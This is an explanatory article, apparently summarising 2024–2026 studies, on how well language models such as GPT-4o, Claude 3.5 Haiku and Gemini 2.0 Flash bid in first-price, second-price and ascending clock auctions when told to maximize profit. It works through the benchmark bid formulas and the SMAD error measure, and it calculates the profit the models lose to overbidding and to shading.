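# Do language models told to maximize profit bid optimally in auctions?

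## How the auctions, the optimal bids and the experiments work

An auction sells an item to one of several bidders, at a price that depends on what they offer. For the simpler kinds of auction, economists have worked out exactly how much a bidder who cares only about profit should offer. This makes auctions a convenient test for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher can describe an auction to a model, tell it what the item is worth to it, instruct it to maximize its profit, and compare its bid with the optimal one.

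Comparing a model's bids with the optimal bid measures how far off the model is, and should show whether the instruction changes more than the model's tone. A model trained on plenty of economics will readily write that it is going to maximize its profit, but readers can't tell from that statement alone whether it bids that way.

### Three ways to sell one item

For example, three bidders compete for an item that is worth 45 dollars to Andy, 30 to Betty and 15 to Charles. Each knows only their own value. The winner's profit is their value minus the price, and the losers make nothing.

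In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. If Andy bids his full value of 45, he wins but gains nothing, so to profit he has to bid below his value, which economists call shading. The more he shades his bid, the more he gains if he wins, but the less likely he is to win.

In a second-price auction, the bids are also sealed and the highest bidder still wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, Andy wins, pays Betty's 30 and makes a profit of 15. His bid determines whether he wins but doesn't affect what he pays.

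In an ascending clock auction, the price starts at zero and rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder decides whether to stay or leave for good. Charles drops out at about 15 and Betty at about 30. Only Andy is left, so the auction ends and he pays about 30. The outcome is the same as in the second-price auction, but bidders answer a series of yes-or-no questions instead of submitting one sealed bid. The remaining bidders are told about each departure in an open clock auction but not in a closed one.

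In all of this the values are private, meaning that Andy would learn nothing about what the item is worth to him from knowing what it is worth to Betty. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where your valuation does not depend on how much anyone else would enjoy the evening. Other items have a common value, which the Academy describes as uncertain beforehand but in the end the same for everyone, such as the volume of minerals in a particular area.

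Now suppose the item is a jar of coins that holds 27 dollars, and 45, 30 and 15 are only the bidders' estimates of what is in it. If Andy treats his 45 as a private value and bids 30 in a first-price auction, he will probably win the jar and lose 3 dollars. He wins because his estimate is the highest of the three, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse.

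### The optimal bids

How much a bidder's best bid depends on rivals' bids varies by auction format, and in some formats it doesn't depend on them at all. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) says a bidder has a dominant strategy when no alternative bid gives a higher payoff for any fixed set of opponents' bids. In the second-price auction with private values, the dominant strategy is to bid one's value, so Andy bids 45, Betty 30 and Charles 15. In the clock auction, the equivalent is to stay while the price is below one's value and leave when it gets there.

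The first-price auction has no dominant strategy. If Andy somehow knew that the highest rival bid would be 20, he should bid a few cents over 20, and if he knew it would be 29 he should bid a few cents over 29. Theory therefore looks for an equilibrium, a set of bidding rules (one per bidder) from which nobody gains by departing alone. Suppose there are n bidders, that their values are independent draws from a range starting at zero with all amounts equally likely, and that they are risk neutral, meaning that they care about their average profit and nothing else. The equilibrium rule is then

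benchmark bid = (n − 1)/n × value

so three bidders should each bid two thirds of their value. Andy bids 30, Betty 20 and Charles 10. With two bidders the fraction would be a half and with ten it would be nine tenths, because more rivals leave less room for shading.

In the example, Andy pays 30 under either rule, his own bid in one case and Betty's in the other. The two prices match exactly only because of the three values chosen, but the average prices are equal. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, William Vickrey showed that the best-known auction formats bring the seller the same expected revenue if all bidders are rational and risk neutral.

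Bidding one's value in a second-price auction with private values is optimal however rivals bid, but the two-thirds rule for first-price auctions is guaranteed to be optimal only if rivals follow it too. A model that departs from the two-thirds rule could therefore, in principle, be responding sensibly to rivals who don't follow it. Rivals' behavior can't justify bidding something other than one's value in the second-price auction.

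### How a simulated auction runs

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran more than 1,000 auctions in experiments of this kind for *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, last revised in September 2026. They mainly wanted to find out whether models make the same mistakes as people, and they used theory as a reference point for that comparison. Their data also show how far each model's bids are from the optimum.

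For each auction, a computer program draws three values at random between 0 and 49, with all amounts equally likely, and sends a separate request to the same model for each of the three bidders. The model therefore always bids against two copies of itself. Each copy gets a name, the names of its rivals, its own value and a text with the rules. The first-price text explains how the values are drawn and that everyone bids privately at the same time, in steps of 10 cents. It says that "The highest bidder wins the prize and pays their bid amount." It also explains that a winner's earnings rise by the value and fall by the bid, while a loser's earnings don't change. The second-price text differs only in the paragraph about winning and paying.

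The profit instruction comes after the rules. It includes a reminder that there is only one opportunity to bid, followed by the sentence "Your top priority is to place a bid that maximizes your expected profit." Maximizing expected profit means seeking the highest profit on average, with no extra weight on the fear of losing, as the two-thirds rule assumes. A person who bids above the benchmark because he dislikes losing is not making a mistake given his own goals, but dislike of losing does not justify a higher bid from a model given this instruction.

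The model must reply with a plan of at most 100 words, followed by its bid as a number. Because the model writes the plan first, the plan could help it find the bid, but it doesn't necessarily reveal how the model computed the bid. The program then extracts the number, determines the winner, applies the payment rule and records everyone's profit. The next auction uses new values, and the model has no memory of the last one.

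The samples are modest. For the first-price auction with private values, Shah and colleagues have 285 usable bids from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 87 to 90, or about 30 auctions' worth, from each of the other four models.

In the clock auction, the program asks each copy at every 50-cent step whether it wants to stay. This auction differs from the sealed-bid case in two ways. First, the bidders' values are not independent, because each is the sum of a part that all three bidders share, between 0 and 29, and a personal part between 0 and 20. A high value therefore suggests that the rivals' values are also high. The benchmark is still to stay until the price reaches one's value, but the fair comparison is with a sealed second-price auction that uses the same kind of values. Second, the winner never drops out, so how high it would have gone is unknown, and the only usable bids are the prices at which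 the losers drop out.

Zhu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, use much the same set-up for second-price and clock auctions. They draw whole-number values from 0 to 49 independently in both formats, which makes their clock results easier to compare with the sealed-bid ones. One difference is that the prompt templates they print contain the rules, the bidder's value and the reply format, but no instruction to maximize profit. Their bidders read how earnings rise and fall and have to infer that higher earnings are better.

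### Why experimenters hand out values and a goal

Bidders are told what the item is worth to them, a practice that comes from laboratory experiments with people. If someone bids 30 dollars for a painting, an observer can't tell whether it is worth 30 to her and she is bidding her full value, or it is worth 45 and she is bidding a third less. Without knowing her value, the observer can't work out the optimal bid or measure how far she is from it.

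Experimental economists get around this by assigning the value themselves. They tell a subject that the item is worth 45 dollars to her, and if she wins at a price of 30, they pay her the difference of 15. As long as she prefers more money to less, she has a reason to act as though the item were worth 45, and the experimenter knows the figure. The method is called induced value, after a paper by the economist Vernon Smith (1976). *Experimental economics* starts from the premise that the decisions of "suitably motivated" people in a laboratory can help develop and verify theories of the economy at large.

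Shah and colleagues copy this design but replace payment with an instruction to maximize profit, since a language model receives no money. In the human experiments they use for comparison, subjects were paid according to their results and encouraged to earn as much as they could. The question is more or less whether the instruction can affect a model's bids as payment affects a person's.

A wrong bid alone can't establish why the model made it. If a model with a value of 45 bids 40 in a first-price auction with three bidders, it may have been pursuing profit and miscalculated, or the instruction to maximize profit may have had little effect on its bid. Distinguishing these explanations takes further experiments, such as ones that change the instruction but keep the auction rules the same. A correct bid is also ambiguous, though this is less worrying. For example, bidding one's value in a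 second-price auction is a famous textbook result, which a model might recall without working anything out.

### Measuring the error in a bid

To compare formats Shah and colleagues need one number per model and auction. They use the scaled mean absolute deviation, or SMAD:

SMAD = 100 × (average distance between bid and benchmark bid) ÷ (average benchmark bid)

The calculation covers losing bids as well as winning ones. In an invented example where Andy, Betty and Charles bid 36, 22 and 9 in the first-price auction, it includes all three bids.

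| Bidder | Value | Benchmark bid | Actual bid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy | 45 | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| Betty | 30 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Charles | 15 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 30 | 20 | 22.3 | 3 |

The average distance is 3 and the average benchmark bid is 20, so SMAD is 100 × 3 ÷ 20 = 15 percent. In the same auction, SMAD would be 50 percent if all three bidders bid their full values and 100 percent if they all bid zero.

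SMAD ignores the direction of an error, so Andy's overbid of 6 and Charles's underbid of 1 add up rather than partly cancel. Shah and colleagues therefore also count the bids above and below the benchmark, excluding those within 2 percent of it. Zhu and colleagues report average errors in dollars, both signed and absolute.

The scaling also means that the same percentage can represent different amounts of money in different auctions. In a second-price auction, the same three bidders have an average benchmark of 30, so an average error of 3 dollars would be 10 percent instead of 15.

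More importantly for a question about profit, SMAD measures errors in bids, not the earnings lost to them, and the two can differ greatly. In the table, Andy wins and pays 36, for a profit of 9. If he had bid his benchmark of 30, he would still have beaten Betty's 22 and made 15, so his error of 6 dollars cost him 6 dollars. Betty's error of 2 cost her nothing, since she loses with a bid of either 20 or 22, and Charles's error cost him nothing either.

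In a second-price auction, even a large bidding error can leave profit unchanged. If Andy bids 38 instead of 45 and Betty bids 30, he wins, pays 30 and makes the same profit of 15 that he would have made by bidding 45. But if Betty's value and bid are 40, his bid of 38 loses him an item he could have won at a profit of 5. The loss from a mistake depends on the other bids, so a model with a SMAD of 15 percent could lose much more than 15 percent of the profit it should have earned, or almost none.

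### Which models, and how old they are

The table lists the models used in the two papers' main experiments. It gives each model's version date where Shah and colleagues report one, and its release year otherwise.

| Model | Company | Date | Type | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 2024 | small, open weights | Shah and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | August 2024 | large | both |
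| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | October 2024 | large | both |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | February 2025 | large | both |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 2025 | open weights | both (Shah and colleagues in one side test) |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | August 2025 | reasoning model | Shah and colleagues |

"Open weights" means anyone can download the model and run it. A reasoning model is trained to spend extra computation, usually on a long chain of text, before it answers. GPT-5 mini is the only reasoning model in the table. Zhu and colleagues also tested a separate panel of more capable models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

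Both papers are dated September 2026, but most of their figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Zhu and colleagues chose their four main models because they can follow the task but still make enough errors to study, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking of current capabilities. An average over such models will understate how well the best language models bid.

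## First-price auctions: models shade their bids too little

Language models without reasoning training usually bid too high in first-price auctions. Shah, Zhu and colleagues reported this in *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (2025), an earlier version of the study described above. The current version reports it for three of its five models. These models bid below their values, but only by about half as much as the benchmark requires.

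Each model bids against copies of itself, which also bid high. The derivation of the two-thirds rule shows that, for nearly any plausible pattern of overbidding by the copies, high bids are still not a sensible reply.

### The best reply to rivals who overbid

A bidder with value v who bids b earns v − b if she wins and nothing if she loses, so

average profit = (v − b) × (chance that b wins)

Suppose she has two rivals who each bid two thirds of their values, and all values between 0 and 49 are equally likely. A rival bids less than b when his value is less than 1.5b, which has a probability of 1.5b/49. Both rivals bid less than b with a probability of (1.5b/49)², so

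average profit = (v − b) × (1.5b/49)²

The constant (1.5/49)² does not affect which bid is best, so she can drop it and maximize (v − b)b², which equals vb² − b³. Its slope, 2vb − 3b², reaches zero at b = 2v/3. Bidding two thirds of her value is therefore the best reply to rivals who bid two thirds of theirs, so the rule is an equilibrium. With n − 1 rivals, b² becomes bⁿ⁻¹, and the same steps give a bid of (n − 1)/n of value.

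The rule has a more intuitive form that also holds when some values are more likely than others. According to *Open vs. Sealed* (2026), an analysis of auctions among blockchain traders, in equilibrium a bidder bids what the highest rival value would be, on average, if it were below her own. If her value is 30 and both rivals' values are lower, the higher of the two is 20 on average, so she bids 20.

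If the rivals instead bid some other fixed fraction k of their values, a rival bids less than b when his value is less than b/k, and the average profit becomes (v − b) × (b/49k)². Changing k scales the chance of winning by the same proportion for every bid she might consider, so her best bid is still two thirds of her value. She does win less often when rivals bid higher. With a value of 30 and a bid of 20, she wins 37 percent of the time if they bid two thirds of their values, 25 percent if they bid 82 percent and 17 percent if they bid their full values.

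The one exception is when the benchmark bid is higher than the highest bid rivals would make, because the bidder can then bid less and still be certain of winning. For example, rivals who bid half their values never bid more than 24.50, so a bidder with a value of 45 should bid just over 24.50 instead of 30. The exception can only lower the best bid. It never applies against rivals who bid more than two thirds of their values, because their highest possible bid is above 32.67, the highest benchmark bid.

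Rivals could also overbid without bidding a fixed fraction of their values. If they bid $1 less than their values, the best reply is 33 cents below the benchmark. If they bid two thirds of their values plus $3, the best reply is $1 above the benchmark, so some patterns of overbidding do justify bidding a little more. But to justify a bid of $24.60 with a value of $30, rivals would have to add $13.80 instead of $3, and every rival with a value below $41.40 would then be bidding more than the item is worth to them.

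### What the models bid

The table gives Shah and colleagues' first-price results for the four models without reasoning training, along with their estimate for people. The last two columns split up the bids that are more than 2 percent from the benchmark.

| Bidder | SMAD | Overbids | Underbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 86% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 90% | 10% |
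| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 18% | 82% |
| People (reconstructed) | 24.8% | 68% | 32% |

Only about 3 percent of GPT-4o's bids and 1 percent of each of the others' fall within 2 percent of the benchmark. Llama 3 8B, the small model, mostly bids too low rather than too high, and is the furthest off on average. Language models can do this task, since the reasoning model GPT-5 mini has an SMAD of 0.1 percent.

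Nearly all of Claude's errors are overbids, so its SMAD implies a typical bid 24 percent above the optimal two thirds of value, or about 83 percent of value. Zhu and colleagues report the ratio of bid to value directly. In first-price auctions, it is 82 percent for GPT-4o, 85 percent for Gemma 3 27B, 88 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 98 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o therefore shades its bids by 18 percent of value when it should shade them by 33 percent.

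The two studies have fairly similar results for GPT-4o and Gemini but not for Claude, which shades its bids by about 17 percent in one study and hardly at all in the other. The cause is unclear because the prompts differ in several ways, including the profit instruction, and both samples of Claude's bids are small (90 and 177). GPT-4o's ratio is more reliable because it is based on 3,711 bids, though these come from many versions of the prompt.

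Randomness doesn't explain GPT-4o's error. Shah and colleagues varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, and SMAD was 28.1 percent at low temperature, 27.6 at medium and 25.0 at high. Practice didn't help either. In a separate test of 15 rounds with feedback, SMAD was 25.2 percent in both the first five rounds and the last five. The 10-cent steps between permitted bids are also far too small to explain errors of several dollars.

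The close match between the models' SMADs and the human figure of 24.8 percent is partly an accident of the measure. Shah and colleagues did not have the individual human bids, so they reconstructed them from statistics that the economists John Kagel and Dan Levin published in 1993. Those auctions had five bidders, whereas the models bid in groups of three. With five bidders the benchmark is 80 percent of value, so someone who doesn't shade at all has an SMAD of 25 percent, compared with 50 percent when there are three bidders. An SMAD of about 25 percent can therefore mean no shading in the human auctions but half the right amount of shading in the model auctions.

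Shah and colleagues describe the human bids behind their reconstruction as essentially equal to value. About a third of the reconstructed human errors are underbids, so the bids must also vary a good deal. People and these models both tend to bid too high in first-price auctions, but the matching percentages don't show that they overbid to the same extent.

### What the overbidding costs

Suppose a bidder has a value of 30 and her two rivals follow the two-thirds rule. If she bids 20, she wins when both rivals' values are below 30, which happens 37 percent of the time. She makes 10 when she wins, so her average profit is 3.75. If she bids 24.60, which is 82 percent of her value, she wins when both rivals' values are below 36.90, which happens 57 percent of the time. But she then makes only 5.40 when she wins, so her average profit falls by 18 percent, to 3.06.

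The same calculation for the other ratios in Zhu and colleagues gives much larger losses.

| Bid as a share of value | Bid | Chance of winning | Profit on winning | Average profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (benchmark) | 20.00 | 37% | 10.00 | 3.75 | none |
| 82% (GPT-4o) | 24.60 | 57% | 5.40 | 3.06 | 18% |
| 85% (Gemma 3 27B) | 25.50 | 61% | 4.50 | 2.74 | 27% |
| 88% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 26.40 | 65% | 3.60 | 2.35 | 37% |
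| 98% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 29.40 | 81% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 87% |

Small bidding errors reduce profit only slightly. Bidding 21 instead of 20 lowers average profit by less than 1 percent, because the better chance of winning almost makes up for the higher price. As the bid rises further, the loss grows much faster than the bid does. Underbidding also lowers profit. A bid of 15, half of value, earns 3.16 on average, 16 percent less than a bid of 20.

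The loss is larger at high values, where most of the profit lies. A bidder with a value of 49 is certain to win with the benchmark bid of 32.67. If she bids 82 percent of her value instead, she pays 7.51 more and loses 46 percent of her profit. Averaged over all values from 0 to 49, a bidder who always bids 82 percent makes 2.95 per auction instead of 4.08, or 28 percent less. If her bids vary around that percentage, she will usually lose somewhat more.

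In the experiments, the rivals are copies of the same model and also overbid. If they also bid 82 percent of their values, the bidder with a value of 30 makes 2.48 on average by bidding 20 and 2.02 by bidding 24.60. Her own overbidding costs her 18 percent, which she can recover by bidding better, but she can't recover the 1.27 of the original 3.75 that she loses to her rivals' overbidding. The bidders' lost profits go to the seller.

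### Risk aversion or a habit of shading a little

*Learning from Synthetic Labs* suggested that risk aversion might explain the high bids. It cited a 1988 survey by Cox, Smith and Walker of more than 1,500 experimental auctions, which also uses risk aversion to explain why people pay more in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. The current version doesn't repeat the suggestion in its discussion of first-price bids.

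The idea is that a higher bid works like insurance. The bidder gives up some profit on winning in return for a smaller chance of ending up with nothing. Economists often model this by assuming that a profit of x gives the bidder a satisfaction of x to the power r, where r = 1 means risk neutral and a lower r means more cautious. With two rivals she then maximizes (v − b) to the power r, times b², and for n bidders the best bid is

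bid = (n − 1)/(n − 1 + r) × value

Setting r = 1 gives the ordinary benchmark. With three bidders, a bid of 82 percent of value implies r is about 0.44.

If a coin toss pays 10 dollars or nothing, a risk-neutral person would exchange it for 5 dollars, and someone with r = 0.44 would exchange it for about 2. That is very cautious for such small stakes, but not absurd. Claude's 98 percent, however, implies an r of 0.04, and someone that cautious would exchange the coin toss for far less than a cent. Risk aversion is therefore not a plausible explanation for Claude's bids. Even where it could explain a model's bids, they would still be errors, because the models were told to maximize profit.

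The rival explanation is that the model habitually bids somewhat below its value whatever the circumstances, perhaps because its training text often advises bidders to leave themselves a margin. With three bidders, both explanations predict bids that are a constant fraction of value, so data like those above can't distinguish between them. The average might also combine bids a few cents below value with bids far below it, in which case no single r describes the model.

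Changing the number of bidders would distinguish the two explanations. A bidder with r = 0.44 should bid 69 percent of value against one rival and 95 percent against nine. A bidder with a fixed habit would bid 82 percent in both cases, which is well above the benchmark against one rival but below the 90 percent benchmark against nine.

A second-price auction can also help distinguish risk aversion from a habit of bidding below value, because with private values even a very risk-averse bidder does best by bidding her full value. GPT-4o still bids only 88 percent of its value there, which risk aversion can't explain but such a habit could.

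Zhu and colleagues told models to be risk averse in second-price auctions, with a prompt saying the bidder would pay only 4 dollars for a coin toss worth 0 or 10. This corresponds to an r of about 0.76, much less cautious than GPT-4o's ordinary first-price bids seem to be. The average bid across four models fell from 2.67 dollars below value to 4.71 below. In theory, risk aversion should not change bids in a second-price auction, and should raise them in a first-price auction. The models seem to respond to the instruction by bidding less, so it's not obvious that built-in caution of the same kind would raise their first-price bids.

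### When the model knows its chances

*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) ruled out another possible cause of the high bids, wrong guesses about rivals, by telling the models each bid's probability of winning. Without that information, a model might assume that its rivals' bids cluster just below its own value, which would give it a reason to bid close to that value.

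In each first-price auction, the models received a private value and a list of five or seven possible bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. The chances came from past eBay prices for handheld computers, game consoles and watches. The prompt defined the goal as the profit from winning times the chance of winning, so the model only had to do one multiplication per bid and choose the largest result. A simple calculator program did the same calculation for comparison.

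The six reasoning models are small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. When Khaleti and colleagues allowed no reasoning, the models earned 72 to 78 percent of the best available profit, compared with 71 percent for choosing at random. When the researchers made them stop after 768 tokens (words or parts of words), the models' wrong answers cost them 7 to 17 percent of the calculator's profit.

These wrong answers tended to be the highest bid on the list. The researchers shuffled the options and found that this tendency depended on the size of the bid, not its position. For four of the models, choosing the highest bid accounted for more than half of the loss. Arithmetic errors were rarely the cause. In one case, a model worked out that option A was best, then ran out of tokens while calculating option E and answered C, the highest bid.

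Bidding high looks more like what these models do when their calculation is incomplete than like risk aversion. The highest bid always has the best chance of winning, so a risk-averse model would favor it, but that preference should persist when the model has time to finish. When Khaleti and colleagues let five of the models reason for up to 4,096 tokens, the models closed 91 to 100 percent of the gap between their bids without reasoning and the calculator's. The model in the unfinished example went on to choose A. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku are a different kind of model, so the same may not be true of them, but the result shows that a bias towards high bids doesn't require a mistake about rivals.

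### Regret

Economists have also proposed regret as an explanation for people's high bids. A bidder who loses at a price below her value may regret not bidding more, and one who wins easily may regret paying more than necessary. Suppose Andy values an item at 45 dollars and wins it with a bid of 36, and the next-highest bid is 22. He has paid almost 14 dollars more than he needed to. If he never finds out about the 22, he has less reason to lower his bid next time.

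Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok tested this on people in 2008, in first-price auctions against computerized rivals. One kind of feedback showed a losing bidder the winning price and the profit she had missed. The other showed a winner the second-highest bid and how much she had overpaid. They hypothesized that people who received both kinds would bid less on average than people who received only the first.

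*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated this experiment and eight others from operations management with language models as the subjects. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, all without reasoning modes. They received the same tasks and instructions as the human subjects. When a model continued as the same participant, its earlier questions and answers stayed in its context.

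Across the nine experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the models largely reproduced the effects seen in people, often with the same direction and statistical significance, but the spread of individual answers frequently didn't match. A more important limit for judging profit is that the auction hypothesis only compares average bids between two conditions. A model could lower its bids after learning how much it had overpaid, as people are expected to, and still shade them far too little in both conditions.

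## Second-price auctions: models shade when they should bid their value

A bidder in a second-price auction with private values shouldn't shade at all, unlike in a first-price auction. Most language models without reasoning training shade anyway, and GPT-4o does so by about 12 percent of value. This costs them much less than their overbidding does in first-price auctions, and most of the error disappears when the auction uses a rising price instead of sealed bids.

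### Why bidding one's value is optimal

Suppose a bidder values the item at v and the highest rival bid is m. If she wins, she pays m and makes v − m, and if she loses, she makes nothing. Her bid determines whether she wins but doesn't affect the price she pays. She wants to win when m is below v and lose when m is above v, and a bid of v achieves both.

The table works through the cases for a value of 30, comparing a bid of 30 with bids of 26 and 34.

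| Highest rival bid | Profit if she bids 30 | If she bids 26 | If she bids 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 26, such as 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Between 26 and 30, such as 28 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Between 30 and 34, such as 32 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Above 34, such as 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 30 does at least as well as the other bids in every row. If she bids 26, she can miss an item she would have won at a profit, and if she bids 34, she can win one at a loss. Choosing a different low or high bid only moves the boundaries of the middle rows, so the argument holds for every bid below or above her value. If the highest rival bid is exactly 30, she makes no profit whether she wins or loses.

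This argument doesn't depend on probabilities, so a bidder's attitude to risk makes no difference. In a first-price auction, a cautious bidder can accept a smaller profit for a better chance of making one. She can't do that here, because bidding below her value never lowers the price she pays, and bidding above it adds only wins that lose money. Zhu and colleagues note that bidding one's value remains dominant for anyone who prefers more money to less. Wanting to avoid regret is no reason to bid differently either, since a bidder who bid her value and then sees all the other bids will find that no different bid would have earned her more.

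### What the models bid

The table gives Shah and colleagues' second-price results for independent private values. The last two columns again split the bids more than 2 percent from the benchmark, which is now the bidder's value.

| Bidder | SMAD | Bids at or near value | Underbids | Overbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 31% | 81% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 27% | 33% | 67% |
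| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 74% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 4% | 94% | 6% |
| People (reconstructed) | 5.6% | 27% | 8% | 92% |

The three large models are much closer to the benchmark than they were in first-price auctions, where their SMADs were between 24 and 28 percent. The scaling exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the average benchmark bid is about 24.50 in second-price auctions and 16.33 in first-price auctions. In dollars, GPT-4o's average error falls by about half, from about 4.50 to 2.13, while its SMAD falls by two thirds.

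Llama 3 8B gets worse. If all its errors were underbids, its average bid would be 45 percent of value in the second-price auction and 41 percent in the first-price one. Some are overbids, so the true averages are higher, but it seems to bid very roughly half its value under both rules.

GPT-4o's 8.7 percent probably makes it look slightly better than it is. In the same study, its SMAD was 14.8 percent at low temperature and 12.9 percent at high temperature. In the test of 15 rounds with feedback, its SMAD rose from 12.8 percent in the first five rounds to 14.5 percent in the last five, so practice did not help here either. Underbids outnumbered overbids by at least four to one at all three temperatures.

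People make the opposite mistake. In the experiments by Kagel and Levin, 67 percent of human bids were above value, 27 percent were at value and 6 percent were below. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes how someone could be tempted to overbid. If a bidder values the item at 40, raising her bid to 50 improves her chance of winning. She has to separate the cases to see that all the extra wins come at prices above 40. A bidder who shades presumably makes a different mistake and treats her bid as the price she would pay.

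Zhu and colleagues also found underbidding. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid 0.5 dollars below value, Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.6, GPT-4o 3.3 and Gemma 3 27B 5.3. Some individual bids were 10 to 20 dollars off. Claude's average error is small partly because its overbids and underbids cancel. In a larger set of baseline bids, its average error regardless of direction was about 2 dollars.

Claude doesn't consistently err in one direction. Two thirds of its deviating bids in the table above are overbids, but 70 percent are underbids in Shah and colleagues' other second-price auction, where part of the item's value is common to all bidders. In Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, Claude bids slightly below value on average, but in a smaller side test it bids 7 percent above. These samples contain between 90 and 267 bids. Claude may err in both directions, with the balance depending on the sample and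 the wording.

### One habit under three payment rules

The prompt includes the payment rule, but the models often plan as if they were in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o has a value of 34, writes "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bids 33.90. In a first-price auction, winning with that bid would earn a profit of 10 cents. In a second-price auction, the profit from winning is 34 minus the next-highest bid, so lowering one's own bid does not increase it.

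Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o's bids from first-price and third-price auctions, so they could check whether its habit of bidding below value depends on the payment rule. In a third-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. Bidding below value is clearly wrong there, and the equilibrium bid is above value. For example, a bidder with a value of 30 who faces bids of 35 and 10 would gain by bidding above 35, because she would win and pay only 10. With n bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range starting at zero, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/(n − 2) times value, which is twice value for three bidders.

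GPT-4o stated an intent to shade in 66 percent of its plans for first-price auctions, 68 percent for second-price auctions and 60 percent for third-price auctions. The table compares its bids with the equilibrium bids and the other models' bids, all as shares of value.

| | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with three bidders | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
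| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Moving from the first-price to the second-price rule should raise bids by 33 percent of value, but GPT-4o raises its bids by only 6 percent, and Gemma lowers its own. Moving to the third-price rule should then double the bids, but none of the four models raises them.

All of GPT-4o's ratios pool many variants of the prompt, including ones that add advice on how to reason or tell the model how to feel about risk. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's second-price bids average 3.3 dollars below value, on an average value of 24.50 dollars. That implies a ratio of about 0.87, close to the pooled figure of 0.88. The other models' rows come from 150 to 330 plans per rule.

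Misnaming the auction explains some of the shading, but only for Claude, which called the second-price auction "first-price" in about 19 percent of its 150 baseline plans. The other three models never did. Zhu and colleagues found the largest errors in plans that had no rule linking the bid to value, so shading isn't the whole problem.

GPT-4o seems to be pursuing the right goal with a rule of thumb from a different type of auction. A missing goal is unlikely to explain its shading, since it also mostly underbids in Shah and colleagues' study, where the prompt includes the profit instruction. Its plans also frequently mention profit.

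### What the shading costs

Suppose a bidder values the item at 30 and her two rivals bid their own values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 49. If she bids 30, she wins 37 percent of the time and pays 20 on average when she wins, so her average profit is 3.75. She earned the same average profit in the first-price benchmark.

Suppose she bids 26.40, or 88 percent of her value. The result changes only if the highest rival bid is between 26.40 and 30, which happens 8.5 percent of the time. In those cases she misses out on an average profit of 1.76. The shading therefore costs her about 0.15 per auction, or 4 percent of her profit.

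In the first-price example, bidding 82 percent of value instead of two thirds cost her 18 percent of her expected profit. That error was larger in dollars than the second-price error, 4.60 against 3.60, but this explains little of the difference in losses, because an underbid of 4.60 in the second-price auction would cost only 6 percent. The first-price loss is larger mainly because overbidding raises the price of every item she would have won anyway, while shading in a second-price auction does not change those prices and loses her only the items on which she would have made the least.

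If she always bids a fraction k of her value, with truthful rivals, the share of the best available profit that she keeps is

share kept = 3k² − 2k³

for any k up to 1, whatever her value. At 0.88 the share is 96 percent. Gemma's 0.82 would keep 91 percent and Gemini's 0.93 nearly 99 percent. Large errors are another matter, since a bidder who offers half her value keeps only half the profit, and Llama 3 8B may not be far from that.

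The formula understates the loss if the fraction varies. If a model bids its full value half the time and 76 percent of it the other half, the average is still 88 percent, but the loss rises from 4 percent to 7 because it grows faster than the amount of underbidding. GPT-4o's bids vary, and nearly a third of them are at or near value in Shah and colleagues' sample, so its actual loss against truthful rivals is probably above 4 percent. That would still be well below the 28 percent loss, averaged over all values, from always bidding 82 percent of value in first-price auctions.

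Profit alone would be a misleading measure when a model bids against copies of itself. If all three bidders shade to 88 percent of value, the same bidder wins as before, but the price falls by 12 percent. A bidder with a value of 30 then averages a profit of 4.65 instead of 3.75 because its rivals shade, at the seller's expense. Each bidder could still do better by bidding its value, which would earn the bidder with a value of 30 an average of 4.84 against the same rivals. The higher profit therefore doesn't show that the models beat the optimal strategy.

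### What the ascending clock changes

Zhu and colleagues compared the sealed bids with a closed ascending clock. The table shows the average error in dollars for each format.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

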